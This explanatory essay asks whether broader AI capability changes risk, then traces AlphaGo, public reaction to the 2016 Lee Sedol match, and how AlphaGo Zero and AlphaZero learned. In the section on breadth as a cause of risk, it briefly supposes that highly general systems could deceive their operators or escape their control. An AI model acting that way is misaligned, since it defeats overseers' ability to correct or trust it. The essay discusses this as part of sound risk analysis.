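# Whether Broader AI Capability Changes the Assessment of Risk: From AlphaGo to General-Purpose Models

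## What narrow and broad capability mean, and two ways breadth can bear on risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how well they perform a task and in how many kinds of task they perform. For most of the field's history, the strongest systems did one thing. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the human world champion in 1997, and AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat one of the best human players of the board game Go in 2016. Each could play only one game. By contrast, a single large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can translate, write software, summarise reports and answer questions about chemistry. Developers train it on a very large body of text.

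People who worry about AI often point to the shift from narrow to broad capability. They may mean that a single system doing many kinds of work shows AI is progressing faster than they had thought, or that such a system is more dangerous than a specialized one. These claims require different evidence, and either could be true without the other.

### Depth and breadth

The usual vocabulary comes from *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Depth is how well a system performs a given task compared with people. Breadth, or generality, is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a chosen standard. Morris and colleagues grade depth by comparing a system with adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent"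 system at least matches the median skilled adult, an "Expert" system the 90th percentile and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. For example, they would compare a system's written English only with that of fluent, literate adults.

A system can perform very well at one task without being general, and a general system can perform poorly. Morris and colleagues rate AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, as Superhuman and narrow. They rate the ChatGPT of September 2023 as general but only "Emerging", which means about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better, on most tasks. The ChatGPT rating is long out of date. By the time of the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by over 100 experts, leading systems were passing professional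 licensing exams in law and medicine.

How broad a system is depends on how well it must perform a task for that task to count. In the 2023 scheme, a general system qualifies for a level only if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, though it may do far better on some. With a lower threshold, the same model counts as broader. The choice of threshold matters because language models' abilities are so uneven. Bengio and colleagues describe systems that answer expert-level science questions yet have trouble counting the objects in a picture.

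It also depends on how tasks are counted. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) gives the example of a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. Its use could be described as "social media", "translation", or "next-token prediction" (guessing the next fragment of text, the underlying operation). The model looks broad under the first description and narrow under the last, although it is the same model. If "social media" counts as the use, a standard encryption routine would even count as more general-purpose than the model, because more kinds of software rely on the routine.

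One way to measure breadth is to fix a list of abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes ten broad abilities from a theory of human cognition and gives each a weight of 10%, so a system that was perfect at mathematics and useless at everything else would score 10%. This weighting deliberately favors breadth over depth. A different list would give a different score, which is one reason some researchers have instead tried to measure breadth from statistical patterns in test results.

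Dividing AI systems into "narrow" and "general" is rather crude. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) instead rates generality on a scale from 0 (no ability at any task) to 5 (ability at every human cognitive task). It gives AlphaGo a 1, a Waymo self-driving car a 2 for the set of tasks that driving involves, and ChatGPT-3.5 a 3. A scale suits questions about risk better, since nobody has shown that danger begins at a particular line between narrow and general.

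### Three things that people call "general"

In 2017 DeepMind described AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) through self-play, which means it improved by playing against copies of itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) calls the algorithm general-purpose, which is reasonable because it used almost the same settings and network design for all three games. But each game required a separately trained instance, and the instance that mastered chess cannot play Go, so the method was general while each trained system was narrow. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) classes AlphaZero as narrow AI for much the same reason, and reserves "general" for a program that solves problems in different fields without retraining for each.

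The method was still an advance on older chess programs. Stockfish, the champion program that AlphaZero beat, relied on hand-coded features, such as pawn structure and king safety, and on many chess-specific shortcuts for deciding which lines of play to search. Programmers would have had to replace most of this to make it play Go. AlphaZero didn't need that rewriting, but it still had to be retrained for each game. With a language model, the user can often switch tasks by typing a different request, without any rewriting or retraining.

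"General" can also describe a product. A company might put several narrow systems behind one interface, so that an app passes a chess position to a chess engine and a sentence to a translation program. Lawyers make a related distinction between a model and a system. The IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from a professional association for privacy specialists, gives the example of a self-driving car, a single system with separate models for steering, braking and other tasks. To its user, such a bundle may look as broad as a general-purpose model, but the app can't explain in French why a chess move was bad unless an engineer has connected the parts to do so. Real products often combine both approaches, because developers now give language models access to outside tools.

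| System | What it takes to add a new kind of task | What one finished system does | What is general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish (2016 version) | Programmers write new features and search rules | Chess | Nothing |
| AlphaZero | Developers encode the new game's rules and train a new network from scratch | One game: chess, shogi or Go | The method |
| A language model such as GPT-5 | Often nothing beyond a request in ordinary words | Translation, programming, summarising and much else | The trained model |
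| An app that routes requests to separate programs | Engineers build or buy another program and connect it | Each component does one task | The interface |

European law follows the third row. The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test for this. Training must have used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic), and the model must be able to generate language, or images or video from text.

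A model trained only to play chess or video games falls outside the definition even at 10^24 operations, ten times the threshold. A model that only transcribes speech is also excluded, although it passes both parts of the test. The European Commission calls computing power an imperfect proxy for generality. It singles out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason to an extent that no other medium allows.

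### Misuse, loss of control and repeated failure

Misuse and loss of control come up repeatedly in arguments about broad systems. Misuse means people deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, for example to run scams, break into computers or plan an attack with a biological weapon. Loss of control means AI systems acting against the intentions of the people responsible for them, when those people cannot readily stop or correct the systems. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which nobody has control and there is no clear way to regain it.

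The remaining kind is one failure repeated wherever the same model is in use. It requires neither a malicious user nor a system that resists correction. In a hypothetical example, three lenders each use their own screening model, and each model wrongly rejects one in ten sound applicants. If the errors are independent, a sound applicant has a one in a thousand chance of being rejected by all three lenders. If the lenders share a model, that chance is one in ten. The average number of wrongful rejections is the same in both cases, but with the shared model, an applicant wrongly rejected by one lender is rejected by all three.

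Researchers call this arrangement algorithmic monoculture. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised the concern in 2021. As *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises it, when institutions share a model, its errors become perfectly correlated and the benefit of having many decision-makers disappears. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) replies that the common objections to monoculture either fail or are not decisive. It accepts that a variety of algorithms has an informational advantage, provided that the single algorithm is only about as good as each of the alternatives. If the shared model is much more accurate than anything the lenders could build separately, they may do better to accept the correlation.

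Monoculture can arise without breadth, as it would if every bank used the same credit-scoring formula. Breadth can extend it across different kinds of work. One model may serve banks, hospitals and software companies, and a flaw in it can then appear in all of them at once. Similarly, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel judge highly specialised systems unlikely to cause effects across several sectors, and warn that general ones may carry risks from one sector into another.

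### Breadth as evidence and breadth as cause

Breadth can be evidence that more capable AI systems are nearer, or will arrive faster, than expected. It can also be a cause of risk, if it makes a particular system more dangerous than an otherwise similar narrow one.

A result can matter as evidence about AI progress and hardly at all as a direct source of harm. AlphaGo could affect only the outcome of a game of Go, so its direct risk was negligible, but someone could still reasonably have learned from it about the methods that produced it. OpenAI's o3 is a less obvious case. Bengio (2025), in the first *International AI Safety Report*, took the early test results that OpenAI published in December 2024 as evidence that the pace of progress "may remain high or even accelerate". In the same note, he wrote that there was no information to confirm or rule out major new or immediate risks from o3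 itself.

Conversely, the possible harm from a model can grow without any new evidence about how fast research is moving. This happens if a company takes a model that has been on sale for a year, connects it to email, payment systems and a web browser, and sells it to a thousand firms. Similarly, putting a bundle of old narrow programs behind a new interface makes a broader product without any research advance.

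Breadth itself could plausibly increase risk. A person planning an attack usually needs several skills, and one assistant that helps at every step could stand in for several specialists. A system would probably also need a combination of abilities to escape its operators' control. Morris and colleagues place most concern about human extinction at their two highest levels of general AI, where a system that outperforms its operators on a broad range of tasks might deceive them. They expect the risks from narrow systems, at every level of performance, to come more from human actions.

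But breadth can also reduce risk. The same work warns that strong chemical engineering knowledge acquired before strong ethical reasoning "may be a dangerous combination". The danger there comes from the missing ethical reasoning, so a broader system that had both abilities might be safer.

The harder problem is to separate breadth from everything that has grown alongside it. The newest general-purpose models are broader than older systems, and they are also deeper, more widely used and better able to act without supervision. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score several of these properties separately, which helps to show the difficulty:

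| System | Autonomy (acting without oversight) | Efficacy (power to affect the world) | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The scores are two researchers' judgements of systems that are now old, but the pattern is still informative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later language model from Anthropic, scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on everything except generality, so on this scale any extra danger it poses comes from something other than greater generality. The Waymo car is narrower than either language model and has more direct power to hurt someone. A fair test of whether breadth causes danger would compare systems that are equally good at the dangerous task, equally autonomous and equally able to use tools, and that differ only in how much else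 they can do. Developers have little reason to build such matched pairs, so most of the available evidence will be less direct.

### How far an observation should move an estimate

For breadth as evidence there is a standard rule, which follows from Bayes' theorem in probability theory. Take two rival hypotheses and an observation. Ask how probable the observation would be if the first hypothesis were true, and how probable it would be if the rival were true. Divide the first number by the second. The result is the likelihood ratio, and it says how far the odds should move:

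odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, to the hypothesis that AI systems will match skilled people at most office work within ten years. Then a new model passes the entrance exams of ten professions. If that result had a 60% chance if the hypothesis is true and a 20% chance if it is false, the likelihood ratio is 3. The odds become 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. But people who expect slower progress may also have expected models to pass exams early, since exams suit language models. If they would have given the result a 50% chance, the ratio is 1.2, and the same result raises the estimate from 20% to only about 23%.

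Surprise alone is therefore a poor guide. Bengio wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, including him, had until recently thought out of reach. Their surprise is a reason to re-examine why they expected otherwise. How much it should change an estimate of the pace of AI progress depends on whether the result was much more likely if progress is fast than if it is slow. A result with a 3% chance if progress is fast and a 2% chance if it is slow would be surprising either way, but it would favor fast progress by a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

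When a model succeeds at many tasks, it is easy to count one observation many times. The ten exam passes are probably not independent evidence. If one underlying improvement lifts a model's performance on many exams together, then after the first pass the other nine were likely on either hypothesis, and they add little. Treating them as independent, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each, would give a combined ratio of about 58, enough to turn odds of 1 to 4 into odds of more than 14 to 1. Selection also weakens the evidence, because companies announce successes more readily than failures. The public observes that a company found some success to announce, which people on both sides would have expected.

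A likelihood ratio applies only to a particular pair of hypotheses. The same ten passes might have a ratio of 3 for fast versus slow progress, but a ratio close to 1 for the hypothesis that this model could help an amateur build a weapon versus the hypothesis that it could not. To find out whether it could, researchers would have to test the model on that work and compare how people do with and without it.

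## 2016: AlphaGo and the public reaction

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Computers had been beating the best humans at chess since 1997, but in 2015 the strongest Go programs still played like good amateurs. Go is harder for computers partly because it has far more possible sequences of moves. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves and a game lasts about 80 moves, which gives roughly 10^124 sequences. A Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150, which gives roughly 10^360.

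No computer can search every possible line of play in chess or Go. Chess programs looked some moves ahead and scored the resulting position with a formula based on things like the number of pieces left. Nobody had found a formula that worked well for Go.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo used neural networks in place of the formula. A neural network is a program whose output depends on a very large number of values set during training. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes one network that proposed moves, another that estimated who was winning, and a search that combined them.

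Training began with 30 million positions from human games on an online Go server. For each position, the "policy network" gave every legal move a probability, and training raised the probability of the move the human had played. The network picked the expert's move 57% of the time on positions not used in training, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. The researchers then made a copy and improved it through self-play, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

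The "value network" took a position and returned a single number, an estimate of the final result. When the team first trained it on the human games, it memorised how particular games had ended, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same result. The team fixed this problem by generating 30 million new positions, each from a different game of self-play.

Before each move, AlphaGo simulated a large number of continuations. Each simulation started from the current position and repeatedly followed the move with the highest value of

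Q + c × P × √(simulations through this position) / (1 + simulations through this move)

Here Q is the average result of the earlier simulations that followed the move, P is the probability the policy network gives the move, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. A move that a human expert would probably play starts with a large bonus. The bonus shrinks as the search tries the move more often, so Q counts for more.

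When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a fast game played to the end from that position, using a cruder program to choose the moves. If the value network gave 0.2 (slightly favorable) and the fast game ended in a loss (−1), the position scored −0.4. That score went into the Q of every move on the path. When its thinking time ran out, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

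The version that averaged the two won at least 95% of games against versions that used only one. Surprisingly, the policy network that imitated humans was more useful inside the search than its stronger copy trained through self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest that this was because people consider a more varied set of good moves. The 2016 program therefore still relied on human knowledge of Go, which its successors soon did without.

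### The matches, and how early they came

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional who had won the last three European championships, by five games to none. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016. AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional on the full-sized board without a head start, and Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought this "at least a decade away".

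That figure is less certain than it sounds. The paper cites a survey of game-playing programs from 2000, a review of computer Go from 2002 and a *Wired* article from 2014, and only the *Wired* article offers much evidence of expectations just before AlphaGo. But Conn (2016) similarly reported in *AlphaGo and AI Fears* that, a few months earlier, most AI researchers would have said a program able to beat the top humans was about ten years away.

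The AI researcher Stuart Russell explained to Conn why they had been wrong. Researchers had assumed that the search and evaluation methods used for chess would not work well for Go, and that a program would first have to learn to break the board into parts, as human players do. AlphaGo did not need to. Russell saw nothing "radically new" in its design, which combined mostly decades-old techniques and ran them with more computing power. Existing methods had gone further than people expected, and AI researchers soon disagreed about what that meant for the rest of the field.

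Go players had another reason for confidence. Fan Hui held the second-lowest of nine professional ranks, while AlphaGo's next opponent, Lee Sedol of South Korea, held the highest and had dominated the game for a decade. Hyung Gu Lynn, writing during the match, recalled that leading professionals, including Lee, had expected an overwhelming human victory. DeepMind was unsure whether AlphaGo would win. David Silver, who led the work, told Gibney (2016) that the company would be "very disappointed" to lose but that humans had tricks it could not train against.

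The match ran from 9 to 15 March in Seoul. AlphaGo won the first three games, Lee won the fourth, and AlphaGo won the last. After the second game, Lee said he was "nearly speechless".

The most famous moment came in that second game, with AlphaGo's 37th move. Professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. The published search rule can still select such a move. With so small a P, the search hardly tries the move at first, but a neglected move's bonus grows with the total number of simulations, so the search eventually reaches it. If the results are good, its high Q then leads the search to favor it. AlphaGo had learned from people which moves to look at first, but the move it finally chose could be one that people would rarely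 play.

### The "AlphaGo shock" in South Korea

Koreans soon called the effect of the match the "AlphaGo shock". *"AlphaGo Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society* (Maeng, 2018) describes it as the first time that all of Korean society had witnessed the power of AI. According to Conn, news reports said that many South Koreans feared AI more than before. Lee apologised to the public for losing.

The discussion moved quickly from Go to the economy. Shortly before the match, the World Economic Forum had promoted the idea of a "Fourth Industrial Revolution", in which AI and related technologies would transform work, and Korean commentators linked the match to this idea. Maeng argues that both phrases were vague enough for different groups to use them to support plans they already had. Two days after the last game, the South Korean government announced that it would put 1 trillion won, then about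 $860 million, into AI research over five years. An announcement that fast probably drew on earlier plans, but the decision to respond by funding more AI still suggests that ministers were at least as worried about falling behind as about the technology itself.

*Us vs. Them (2017)*, a paper presented at the main academic conference on human-computer interaction, reports interviews with 22 people about the match. The participants tended to speak of AlphaGo as an "other", comparable to a human being, and feared that it might come back as a threat to human existence. Interviews are a good way to learn how people connect a board game with a fear of extinction, but we can't tell from 22 of them how common the fear was, or how many of the participants already held it before the match.

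In *Social networks and inference about unknown events*, Bae, Cha and colleagues (2017) surveyed students at Seoul National University before and after the match to study friendship and forecasting rather than fear. They asked the students about their friends in January, for predictions in March, and for their view of the two players in April. Of the 43 students in the main analysis, 33 had expected Lee to win most or all of the games, and only about ten correctly predicted that AlphaGo would win the first game. In April, about 80% of the 37 students still taking part rated AlphaGo the stronger player.

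The paper's main claim is that students whose friends mostly did not know each other forecast better. Eight of 26 such students got the first game right, against two of 17 in more tightly knit circles, but these numbers are very small. The looser group was also more willing to depart from its earlier opinion. The paper prints a p-value of 0.0056 for that difference, but the chi-squared value it gives, 3.64, corresponds to about 0.056, just short of the usual standard for significance. The more useful result here is that well-educated young people in the host city were badly wrong about the match and changed their minds within a month about who was better at Go. The study does not show that they came to expect more from AI in other areas, or to fear it more.

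*Combating Identity Threat of Machine* (Cha, Baek and colleagues, 2019) describes a later experiment in Seoul that tested whether intelligent machines could hurt people's performance on intellectual tasks by undermining their sense of what makes humans special. When this threat was high, participants who had first affirmed other human qualities did better than those who had not, but affirmation made no such difference when the threat was low. This fits the idea that part of the shock was about status, because people could be upset that a machine had beaten humans at Go even if nobody expected to be harmed.

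### Go players and the rest of the world

The Chinese champion Ke Jie had criticised other players for deifying AI. After Lee's defeat, he said on social media, "Even though AlphaGo defeated Lee, it can't defeat me" (*The Alpha and Omega of Go*, The World of Chinese, 2017). A later version of AlphaGo beat him in 2017.

Many players adapted. Minocher (2024), in *The technological drama of AI*, read more than 800 posts from 2016 to 2020 on a mostly North American online Go forum, along with newsletters from the American Go Association. He objects to studies that treat the players as a passive audience. DeepMind did not let the public use AlphaGo, so players helped to build an alternative, Leela Zero. Once similar programs became available in 2017, players began learning from them, and human play moved sharply towards the programs' moves.

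The match was still major news outside East Asia, reaching the front page of *The New York Times* (Curran, Sun and Hong, 2020). Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, compared the win on Twitter to landing on the moon. In *A Sad Victory*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz (2019) wrote that it did not feel to her like a moon landing or the defeat of a disease. She saw no proof yet that AlphaGo made anyone's life better, and she suspected that people might be losing more than they gained.

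### What the British polls can show

British pollsters asked about AI several times in early 2016, but people questioned before the match could not have been reacting to it.

The most widely quoted figures come from a survey of just over 2,000 people that YouGov ran for the British Science Association. Of those surveyed, 36% said that AI posed a threat to the long-term survival of humanity, and 60% said that robots and AI would mean fewer jobs within ten years. These figures can hardly be a response to AlphaGo's victory, although Conn discussed the two together as news from the same week. Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016) reported the results on 11 March, when AlphaGo led by two games to none but had not yet won the match. The interviews must have ended by then, and they probably took place before the first game. At most, respondents might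 have heard about AlphaGo's earlier win over Fan Hui.

The survey is better evidence of what people were already worried about. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reports attitudes toward robots in particular jobs. Some 62% of respondents would not trust robots to fly commercial aircraft and 53% would not trust them to perform surgery, but 70% wanted them to monitor crops and 49% wanted them to do household tasks for elderly or disabled people. Their views depended on the job, and they seem to have been considering what would happen if a machine got that job wrong, which is a sensible way to think about narrow systems.

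The survival figure also depends heavily on the question asked. According to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial intelligence as a top threat to human survival* (2023), only 5% of Britons chose robots or AI in 2016 when asked to name up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. The two results are compatible, because someone can agree that AI is a threat when a pollster suggests it and still think that nuclear war or disease is a much bigger one.

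Two other polls mentioned Go. On 28 January, just after the Fan Hui announcement, YouGov (2016) told 4,389 British adults about the result and asked whether computers would become as intelligent as humans in the next 100 years. No answer drew more than 28%. On 18 March, three days after Lee's last game, YouGov told 5,018 adults that a program had beaten the world champion and asked whether they were more excited or afraid about the future of AI. The answers split 31%, 32% and 37%, so neither fear nor excitement had a majority.

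Of these polls, only the 18 March poll could have captured a reaction to the Lee match, but its results cannot isolate that reaction. YouGov had not asked the same question earlier, so people who answered "afraid" may have been just as afraid in February. It also did not ask a comparison group the question without mentioning Go.

The poll question also starts with a Go program and ends with "the future of artificial intelligence", so the pollster had already generalized from one to the other. Most of the fears on record from 2016 rest on the same generalization. People worried about jobs, human status and survival, but a Go program could directly threaten only the status of Go players.

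The method could reasonably worry someone, since the networks had learned from examples and practice instead of following rules that programmers wrote for Go. Silver and colleagues hoped it would lead to human-level performance on other hard problems. But Go suits the method unusually well, because the rules never change, both players see the whole board, every game has a clear winner, and a computer can easily play millions of games. Nursing and law have none of these features. In March 2016, the result was decent evidence that machines would soon do better at problems that resemble Go, but much weaker evidence about most people's jobs.

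### Deep Blue and AlphaGo compared

This unease predated AlphaGo. After losing to Deep Blue in May 1997, the chess champion Garry Kasparov accused IBM's engineers of cheating and only later withdrew the charge. Infostory's *Deep Blue and Deep Learning* (2018) quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who was alarmed that the machine had "played like a human" in the second game. In 2016, by contrast, the strangeness of AlphaGo's play often unsettled people. Apparently, people can be disturbed both by humanlike play, which intrudes on something human, and by alien play, which nobody understands.

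Bory (2019), in *Deep new*, finds that the companies and the media presented the 1997 Deep Blue match as a struggle between humanity and an obscure, humanlike machine, but presented AlphaGo as a transparent and cooperative partner. Minocher thinks this contrast is too neat. Much of the 2016 coverage still pitted man against machine, and AlphaGo was hardly transparent to players who had no access to it.

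A count of themes in the coverage, in *Between Dystopia and Euphoria*, gives each of them some support:

| Main theme | Deep Blue (34 cases) | AlphaGo (71 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| AI and dystopia | 65% | 28% |
| Human versus computer | 3% | 34% |
| Economy | 12% | 23% |
| Research into AI | 21% | 15% |

Dystopian themes were much less prominent in 2016, as one would expect from Bory's account. But the most common theme for AlphaGo was the contest between human and computer, which is Minocher's point. The Deep Blue column rests on only 34 cases, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, AlphaGo had the more adaptable method and got the less dystopian coverage, so the tone of the press was evidently a poor measure of how much could be learned from each machine about the future of AI.

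Deep Blue searched enormous numbers of positions and evaluated them with a formula that people had written by hand. The Computer History Museum's *AI and Play, Part 2* concludes that grandmaster chess turned out to need little intelligence. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, and it learned from games how to evaluate them.

Minocher notes that IBM spoke of applying its chess system to pharmaceuticals and DNA, much as DeepMind would later speak of proteins and drug discovery. Companies routinely make such claims when publicising a game-playing machine, so the public in 2016 had little reason to treat DeepMind's as evidence that its system would have wider uses. AlphaGo's design was a better reason to expect them, but few viewers would have known about it.

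### The match ten years later

Lee retired from competition in November 2019, telling a Korean news agency that even if he became the best player, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". *Is AI Making Mastery Obsolete?* describes his retirement as the end of a process that began with his confidence before the match. By March 2026 he was an adjunct professor at UNIST, a Korean science university, and he described the match differently. In a statement that DeepMind published for the match's tenth anniversary, he called AlphaGo a "roadmap from the future" that showed the age of AI was about to arrive.

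In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) writes that over 200 million people watched AlphaGo's match, and that he knew the moment it won that the technology was ready for scientific problems. He traces several later systems back to the match, including AlphaFold, whose protein predictions brought him and his colleague John Jumper a Nobel Prize in 2024, and systems for mathematics and programming. This is a founder's account of his own company, written when he knew which projects had worked. Some of these systems are also more closely related to AlphaGo than others. Hassabis calls AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements, the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design because it uses the same kind of search and learning from practice.

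Hassabis does not claim that AlphaGo was a general intelligence, or close to one. He calls even DeepMind's scientific models "highly specialized", and he thinks the largest breakthroughs will need general systems that can connect different subjects. He sees move 37 as only a glimpse of creativity, and thinks a truly general system would have to be able to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go.

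## 2017 to 2018: AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, one method for several games

The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had started by imitating human players, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started the new program from random moves and had it play against itself for three days. It then won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee. By December 2017 DeepMind had used nearly the same procedure for chess and shogi, in a program called AlphaZero. How general that procedure is depends on what the programmers still had to supply.

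### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo had one network to propose moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero combines them in a single network f:

(p, v) = f(s)

The input s consists of the current position, the seven positions before it, and the color of the player to move. The network outputs p, a list of probabilities, one for each move, and v, a number between −1 and 1 that predicts the result for the player to move. Training adjusts the network's weights θ, the values that determine its output.

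The weights start out random, so at first both outputs are meaningless. Training then repeats four steps:

1. In each position of a game against itself, the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, guided by p and v.
2. The search produces a new list of probabilities, π, in proportion to how often it tried each move. The program draws its move from π for the first 30 moves of a game, and after that plays the move the search tried most.
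3. When the game ends, the program scores it under the rules and labels every position with a result z, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
4. Training changes the weights so that p moves toward π and v moves toward z. If the new network wins more than 55% of 400 test games against the best earlier one, it takes over the self-play.

The program improves because the search usually picks better moves than the network alone. Once p is closer to π, the network immediately suggests moves that previously took 1,600 simulations to find, so the next search starts from better suggestions.

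Inside the search, each simulation uses AlphaGo's selection rule, nearly unchanged. From position s, it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

P(s, a) is the network's probability for the move, N(s, a) is the number of earlier simulations that took it, N(s) is the sum of those counts over all moves from s, and c is again the exploration constant. Q(s, a) now averages only the network's predictions v, because AlphaGo Zero no longer plays fast games to the end as a second estimate. During self-play, AlphaGo Zero mixes random noise into P at the start of each search so that the search may try any legal move.

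Suppose a position has three legal moves, c is 1, and the search has run 16 simulations, so √N(s) is 4:

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.6 × 4 / 11 = 0.22 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 × 4 / 6 = 0.20 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.1 × 4 / 2 = 0.20 | 0.20 |

The next simulation follows B, although the network had assigned A a higher probability. If the simulation reaches a new position that the network rates at 0.6 for the player choosing the move, B's count rises to 6 and its Q rises to (5 × 0.3 + 0.6) / 6 = 0.35.

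Step 4 of the training loop minimises a quantity called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + λ‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. The second, called cross-entropy, sums over all moves a and is smallest when p equals π (log is the natural logarithm). The third penalises large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games. In it, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ is a constant, 0.0001.

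In the example, suppose after 100 simulations the search has tried A 20 times, B 70 times and C 10 times, so π is (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). The network had given p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and v = 0.2, and the player went on to win, so z is 1. Without the weights term, the loss is 0.64 + 1.18 = 1.82. If an update shifts p to (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and v to 0.4, the loss falls to 0.36 + 0.83 = 1.19. In practice, each update used 2,048 positions.

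Over the three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. It played its match on a single machine with four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks), while the version that beat Lee used 48. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days. This network won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which was trained partly on human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

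Besides giving up human games, DeepMind changed the program's neural networks. In separate tests, using a newer network design and merging the two networks each added around 600 Elo points. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about three games in four. The program trained for 40 days was rated roughly 1,450 points above the version that beat Lee, so better engineering probably accounts for much of the gain.

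Silver and colleagues also tested more directly what human games contribute, by training a network of the same design to imitate games from an online server. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did (54% against 49%), but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. Amateurs played most of the games it imitated, so the test does not show how well a program could do by imitating only the best players.

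AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself, also learned Go in a different order from people. Beginners learn early about "ladders", long forced capture sequences that can run across the whole board. AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training, when it could already handle far subtler ideas.

### AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go

Chess and shogi suit this kind of network less well than Go does. Pawns move only forward, a queen can cross the board in one move, and games can end in a draw. For AlphaZero, DeepMind changed v to predict the average result, with draws counted as 0, and stopped using the symmetries of the Go board. It also updated one network continuously instead of holding test matches between old and new versions.

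Silver and colleagues reported the first results in the December 2017 preprint. A year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported longer matches in *Science*.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Stockfish, 2016 computer champion | Elmo, 2017 computer champion | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version |
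| Training time (2017) | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Training time (2018) | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| 100-game match (2017) | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 60 wins, 40 losses |
| Longer match (2018) | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | 91% won | 61% won |

In 2017 each program had one minute per move, and in 2018 each had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero's score in chess, counting draws as half, fell from 64% to about 57%, which is still a clear win over 1,000 games. AlphaZero also beat Stockfish with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and it won by a wide margin against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong library of openings. The Go result is more modest because the opponent was the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, not the stronger one trained for 40 days.

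The hardware in these matches is hard to compare. In 2018 Stockfish had 44 ordinary processor cores, while AlphaZero had 44 plus four TPUs, which Stockfish cannot use. Stockfish examined about 60 million positions a second and AlphaZero about 60,000, so AlphaZero's advantage was in choosing which positions to examine.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, a figure that was often repeated, but it used 5,000 TPUs to generate games during those hours and further TPUs to train the network. Generating the games for the full nine-hour training run would have taken a single TPU about five years. The program played 44 million games of chess in that run, so it learned in a short time but needed a very large number of games.

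DeepMind's programmers could reuse a good deal from one game to the next:

| Same for chess, shogi and Go | Separate for each game |
|---|---|
| The training loop and the loss | The trained weights, learned from a random start |
| The tree search | The rules, which programmers coded |
| The basic network design | The format for positions and moves |
| Most other settings | The amount of exploration noise and the learning-rate schedule |

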